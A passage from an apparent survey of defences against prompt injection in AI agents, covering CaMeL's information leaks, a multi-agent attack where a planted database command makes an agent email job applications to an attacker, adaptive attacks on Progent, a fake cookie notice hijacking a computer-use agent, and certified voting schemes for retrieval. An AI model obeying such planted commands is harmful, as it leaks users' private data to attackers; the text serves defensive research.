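The theory also excludes agents whose model reads the result of each tool call before choosing the next one. These agents have no plan to give to a reference agent, so there is nothing to compare them with. The ordinary agents in Costa and colleagues' tests work this way. Dongol also excludes groups of agents that work together, and tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

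Even for agents that plan in advance, relative security depends on what the labels cover. Dongol modelled an agent with CaMeL-style labels and a monitor that blocks private data from being sent to outsiders. The agent had relative security whatever the quarantined model did, but the monitor also blocked the honest reply. In another version, the plan sent "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither digit was private, so the monitor allowed both, but which one was sent could reveal something about the user's private notes. Dongol has not yet analysed CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to prevent this.

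### Gaps around the protected part

*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies two other ways for secrets to escape from CaMeL. In one, a plan changes a variable only when the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the plan changes it. When the balance is high, the variable has no secret label, so the plan can send an email that depends on the variable and reveals that the balance is high.

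The other gap is in the software around the interpreter, which retries when a plan fails. An attacker who can see whether a policy blocked an attempt may learn one bit about a secret. CaMeL doesn't track information through these retries, so an attacker can learn the whole secret one bit at a time. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a programming language for agents that closes both gaps, with a proof checked in Lean. The guarantee is unconditional only for plans that never mark untrusted data as trusted.

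CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one CaMeL agent send a coworker a summary of some job applications. It asked a second CaMeL agent to fetch the applications from a database and a third to send the summary. An attacker had planted a command in the database to email the applications to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly. But the third received the summary as part of its instructions, so its privileged model read the planted command and added an email to the plan that sent the applications to the attacker.

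This is a general problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved, under a mild assumption about what the agents can be asked to do, that protecting each agent separately never gives control-flow integrity to a group of agents with access to untrusted data. They solve this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0% with separate channels. The last two results are hard to tell apart by testing, but only the system with separate channels guarantees control-flow integrity.

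### An attacker who knows the defence

Defences that rely on a model's training have often looked strong until somebody designed attacks specifically for them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that researchers had mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed sets of attacks, and they tested one of these defences, Progent, against adaptive attacks. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools of the same general kind.

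Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules. Ordinary software runs the check, but a language model writes the rules and may loosen them after seeing what the agent's tools return. The researchers attacked this weak point with injected text that presented a harmful action as a routine step somebody had already authorised, hoping the model would permit it.

The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the whole experiment was repeated three times. The table shows the average results over banking, Slack and office tasks.

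| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks. The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack on one small model, using eight tasks from each application. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, so those tasks provide no evidence about Progent. The defended agent also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

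We can show without an experiment that a fixed rule will block the calls it forbids. Ordinary software enforces Progent's rules, but the rules can change in response to untrusted text, so they do not provide precedence. An experiment can measure how often an attacker exploits this, but a certificate would require rules that depend only on trusted instructions.

### Summaries and rankings

Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully enforcing both instruction integrity and data flow integrity. Data flow integrity requires tool calls to respect limits on where data came from and where it may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes leaks that suggest the data flow rating is too high. Qu and colleagues give CaMeL no credit for judgment integrity, because its controls apply to tool calls and do not protect the quality of the quarantined model's answers.

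For example, a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent sends the empty summary to the right person at the right time, so every tool call follows the plan. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in FIDES. A developer could forbid the agent from sending anything based on untrusted text, but then it could not send any summary of those emails.

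Similarly, an interpreter can limit what a shopping agent spends, but it cannot ensure that a dishonest review didn't decide which product came first.

Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL relies on its tools being free of malicious code. An agent might correctly call an image-generating tool that contains hidden code for stealing passwords. This is a practical concern for agents that let users install tools from strangers. They cite an audit of 42,447 such add-ons, which found at least one security weakness in 26.1%.

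### Blocking true approvals

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that isolation blocks genuine approvals along with forged ones, and they cite CaMeL as an example. The criticism is too broad for CaMeL, which lets untrusted text affect which branch of a plan the agent takes. A plan for the refund assistant could ask the quarantined model whether an email reports the department head's approval, and pay the claim if the answer is yes. The assistant would then act on genuine approvals, but it would also pay anyone who forged one. A policy against payments that rest on untrusted text would block both, so isolation leaves the assistant with the same choice between paying forged claims and refusing honest ones.

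Some of the designers' work addresses tasks that depend on untrusted text, though not in reply to Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL asks the user to approve an action when untrusted data would otherwise determine it. This lets a genuine approval through if the user can recognise it. But an attacker can try to deceive the user too, and people who receive many requests may start approving them without reading them.

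In January 2026, two of CaMeL's designers, Ilia Shumailov and Florian Tramèr, helped to apply it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*). Because the screen's contents aren't known in advance, the privileged model writes a plan with branches for many possible situations, such as a website showing a cookie notice. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four in plans for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

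Foerster and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the branches. One attack put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attacker didn't add a step to the plan, but tricked the agent into following one that was already there. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but they expect any such defence to reduce the risk without guaranteeing that the agent takes the right branch.

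## Certificates that limit how much untrusted text can change

Software that enforces an agent's plan cannot stop a dishonest review from deciding which product the agent recommends. But if the agent reads ten reviews, a designer can limit how much any one of them matters. Untrusted text still determines the answer, but the designer can prove that a few dishonest reviewers cannot change it.

### Counting votes

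Suppose an agent searches the web for the year a bridge opened and finds ten passages. Ordinary software puts them all in the model's context together, so one planted passage can affect how the model uses the other nine. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports tests in which one corrupted passage misled such a system 35.7% of the time and three misled it 72.0% of the time.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed reading the passages separately. In the simplest version of the paper's system, RobustRAG, the model answers the question ten times, seeing a different passage each time. Ordinary software then counts the answers and returns the most common one.

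Say that seven passages give 1932, two give 1923 and one gives 1937. If an attacker replaces one of the seven with a passage that gives 1923, the leading answer loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After two replacements the count is 5 to 4, and 1932 still wins. After three it is 4 to 5, and the attacker wins. In general, an answer with a lead of L votes survives k replacements if

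L > 2k.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) traces the same rule to a 2020 defence against tampering with training data.

The proof holds whatever the replacement passages contain. A passage with an injected order, a false date or a clever argument controls only one vote, provided that the model has no tools while it reads the passage. Any two of these ten passages have zero bits of influence over the answer.

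The rule also works in reverse. If an owner sees a count of 7 to 2 to 1 and is sure that attackers replaced at most two of the ten passages, they can conclude that the original passages would have produced the same winner.

Attackers more often add pages than replace them. If three new pages enter the top ten, the three lowest-ranked passages drop out. If all three dropped passages had given 1932, the attacker's answer wins by 5 to 4, as before. If they had given the two losing answers, 1932 wins by 7 to 3. Xiang and colleagues therefore certify an answer against added pages if its lead among the passages that must remain is larger than the number of pages added.

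### RobustRAG's guarantees

Written answers are harder to count than dates, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage.

When all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of the answers to be kept. One planted passage cannot introduce a new keyword by itself, but it can supply the second appearance of a keyword that only one other answer contains. To certify the result, a program tries every combination of keywords that an attacker could add this way and checks the final answer each time. If there are too many combinations to try, the program counts the question as having no guarantee.

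The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, when an attacker may add one passage to the top ten. Another language model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Task | Ordinary system, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about current events | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Short answers about current events | 61% | 64% | 34% |
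| Short answers to general questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Short biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

The 69% means RobustRAG answers 69 of the 100 test questions correctly, whatever the added passage contains. Xiang and colleagues calculated this using the clean passages and the correct answers. A deployed system has neither, so the figure describes only the test set, and an owner can't use it to determine which future answers are safe.

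Guaranteed accuracy can be much lower than accuracy against a particular attack. When the researchers added a passage containing an injected order, RobustRAG answered 64% of the short questions about current events correctly, compared with 1% for the ordinary system. A better attack might push RobustRAG below 64% on those questions, but no single added passage can push it below 34%. The guarantee weakens as more passages are corrupted and reaches zero when five out of ten are.

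### Later certificates

Reducing answers to keywords loses information even when nobody is attacking. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reports that keyword aggregation lost 17 of 92 answers that an undefended system had got right on one set of questions, and 5 of 87 on another.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The model answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. Software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The first model reads that set together and writes the final answer.

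Suppose the checker never makes a mistake, honest documents all agree, and corrupted ones contradict every honest one. No consistent set can then contain both honest and corrupted documents. If fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest documents.

Shen and colleagues also proved a version for checkers that make mistakes. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted, the chance of keeping a corrupted one shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows, provided the checker rarely finds false contradictions between honest answers. With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, its rate of false contradictions must be below about 3%. The checker they used gets about 9% of ordinary test pairs wrong. Some of those errors aren't false contradictions, so the checker may still meet the condition, but the test score doesn't show that it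 does.

When the top-ranked of ten documents contained an injected instruction, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.9 on biographies with this method and 60.4 with RobustRAG.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) represents each document's meaning as a list of numbers. It compares every possible small group of documents and picks the group at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups. Planted documents can provably move the result only a limited distance, as long as most groups contain none of them. For example, ten documents form 45 pairs. Two planted documents leave a majority of 28 pairs without a planted document, but three leave only 21, and the guarantee no longer applies.

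In a test with 20% of the retrieved documents poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. However, Tan and colleagues certify a maximum change in the numbers that represent meaning, and a small change in those numbers could still turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *RAGSentinel* that their filter removes every planted document, but under a stronger assumption. The filter measures how each document shifts the internal numbers of a separate model, then discards the outliers. The proof requires planted documents to be a minority and to cause shifts that differ enough from those of honest documents. Quan and colleagues don't claim that every false document does this, so the certificate doesn't cover everything an attacker might write. In their main tests, attack success rates were at most 11%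 with one poisoned document in ten. With four or five in ten, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

An agent's memory is harder to protect than a fixed collection of documents, because users add to it by talking to the agent. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) protects memory with random sampling. The agent retrieves 20 memory entries, draws five of them at random and answers from those. It repeats the draw until it has five answers, then returns the majority answer. If one of the 20 entries is planted, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which is the certified limit on the attacker's success rate. Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials.

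The same formula gives 40.2% for two planted entries and about 68% for three. An attacker who can keep talking to the agent can keep adding entries, so a guarantee against one entry will soon be of little use.

### When the assumptions fail

These proofs all assume a limit on the number of corrupted documents, and the owner has to set that limit. If the owner allows for two and the attacker controls three, the guarantee no longer applies, and the owner may have no sign that it has failed. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top-ranked sites. But each page gets a vote, and one person can publish many pages. The deep-research agents that Zhang and colleagues studied repeatedly visited sites where anyone can post. Software could give each site one vote instead, but an attacker can register several sites, and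 thousands of honest people on a forum would have to share a single vote.

Honest sources also copy each other. If ten news sites reprint a false press release, its author gets ten votes. Reading the passages separately keeps one passage from affecting how the model reads another, but it can't undo copying that happened before the search. Adding more readers doesn't help if they all see the same material. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) warns that agents sharing a corrupted context may amplify the false information together.

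The software also has to recognise when two answers agree. Sharma points out that if it compares them word for word, three identical malicious answers can beat seven honest answers that are all phrased differently. Sharma therefore has a language model label each answer as correct, malicious or neither before the count. The guarantee then depends on the model's labels, and a model that could always recognise the correct answer would make the vote unnecessary.

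Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. To tell which of two directors was born first, a model may need one passage about each. If it reads them separately, it may answer "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they tested only questions that don't need splitting.

Even a perfect count protects the majority answer whether it is right or wrong. A five-vote lead survives two replaced votes in either case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Condorcet jury theorem to groups of models. More voters help only if each is right more than half the time. With 11 independent sources, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each source is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

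Voting protects users from a single dishonest author, but it also makes the system slower to adopt a correction that only one source has published. When a newly discovered security flaw makes older advice wrong, pages that repeat the old advice may outvote the first accurate article.

### Small changes in wording

Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate, against small changes to a text. Software makes many copies of the text, randomly alters some characters or words in each, runs the model on every copy and takes a majority vote. The certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence of this kind against jailbreaks, assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that attacks weaken gradually instead. In one case, the curve they fitted still gave a success rate of about 10% after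 ten characters had changed. They propose a weaker certificate that allows for this, and leave changes in meaning to future work. Smoothing suits attacks made of strange strings, which a few typos can break, but a claim such as "The department head has aproved this" is still clear despite the typo. A guarantee that similar texts get the same answer can also be undesirable, because adding "not" to that sentence changes only a few characters but should change the assistant's decision.

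### One email

The refund assistant can't use any of these voting schemes to detect a forged approval. It has only one email, so the employee who wrote it controls the only vote. Xiang and colleagues note that when all the passages are in a single group, one corrupted passage can determine the output.

Asking ten copies of the model to vote doesn't help, because all ten votes are based on the same sentence. Splitting the email into sentences doesn't help either, because the employee wrote all of them and only one mentions the approval. If the assistant waits for more emails, the employee can send more.

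Other evidence, such as a calendar entry for the trip or a message from the train company, might show that the employee travelled, but not that the department head approved the cost. A secure record of approvals would settle that without any vote.
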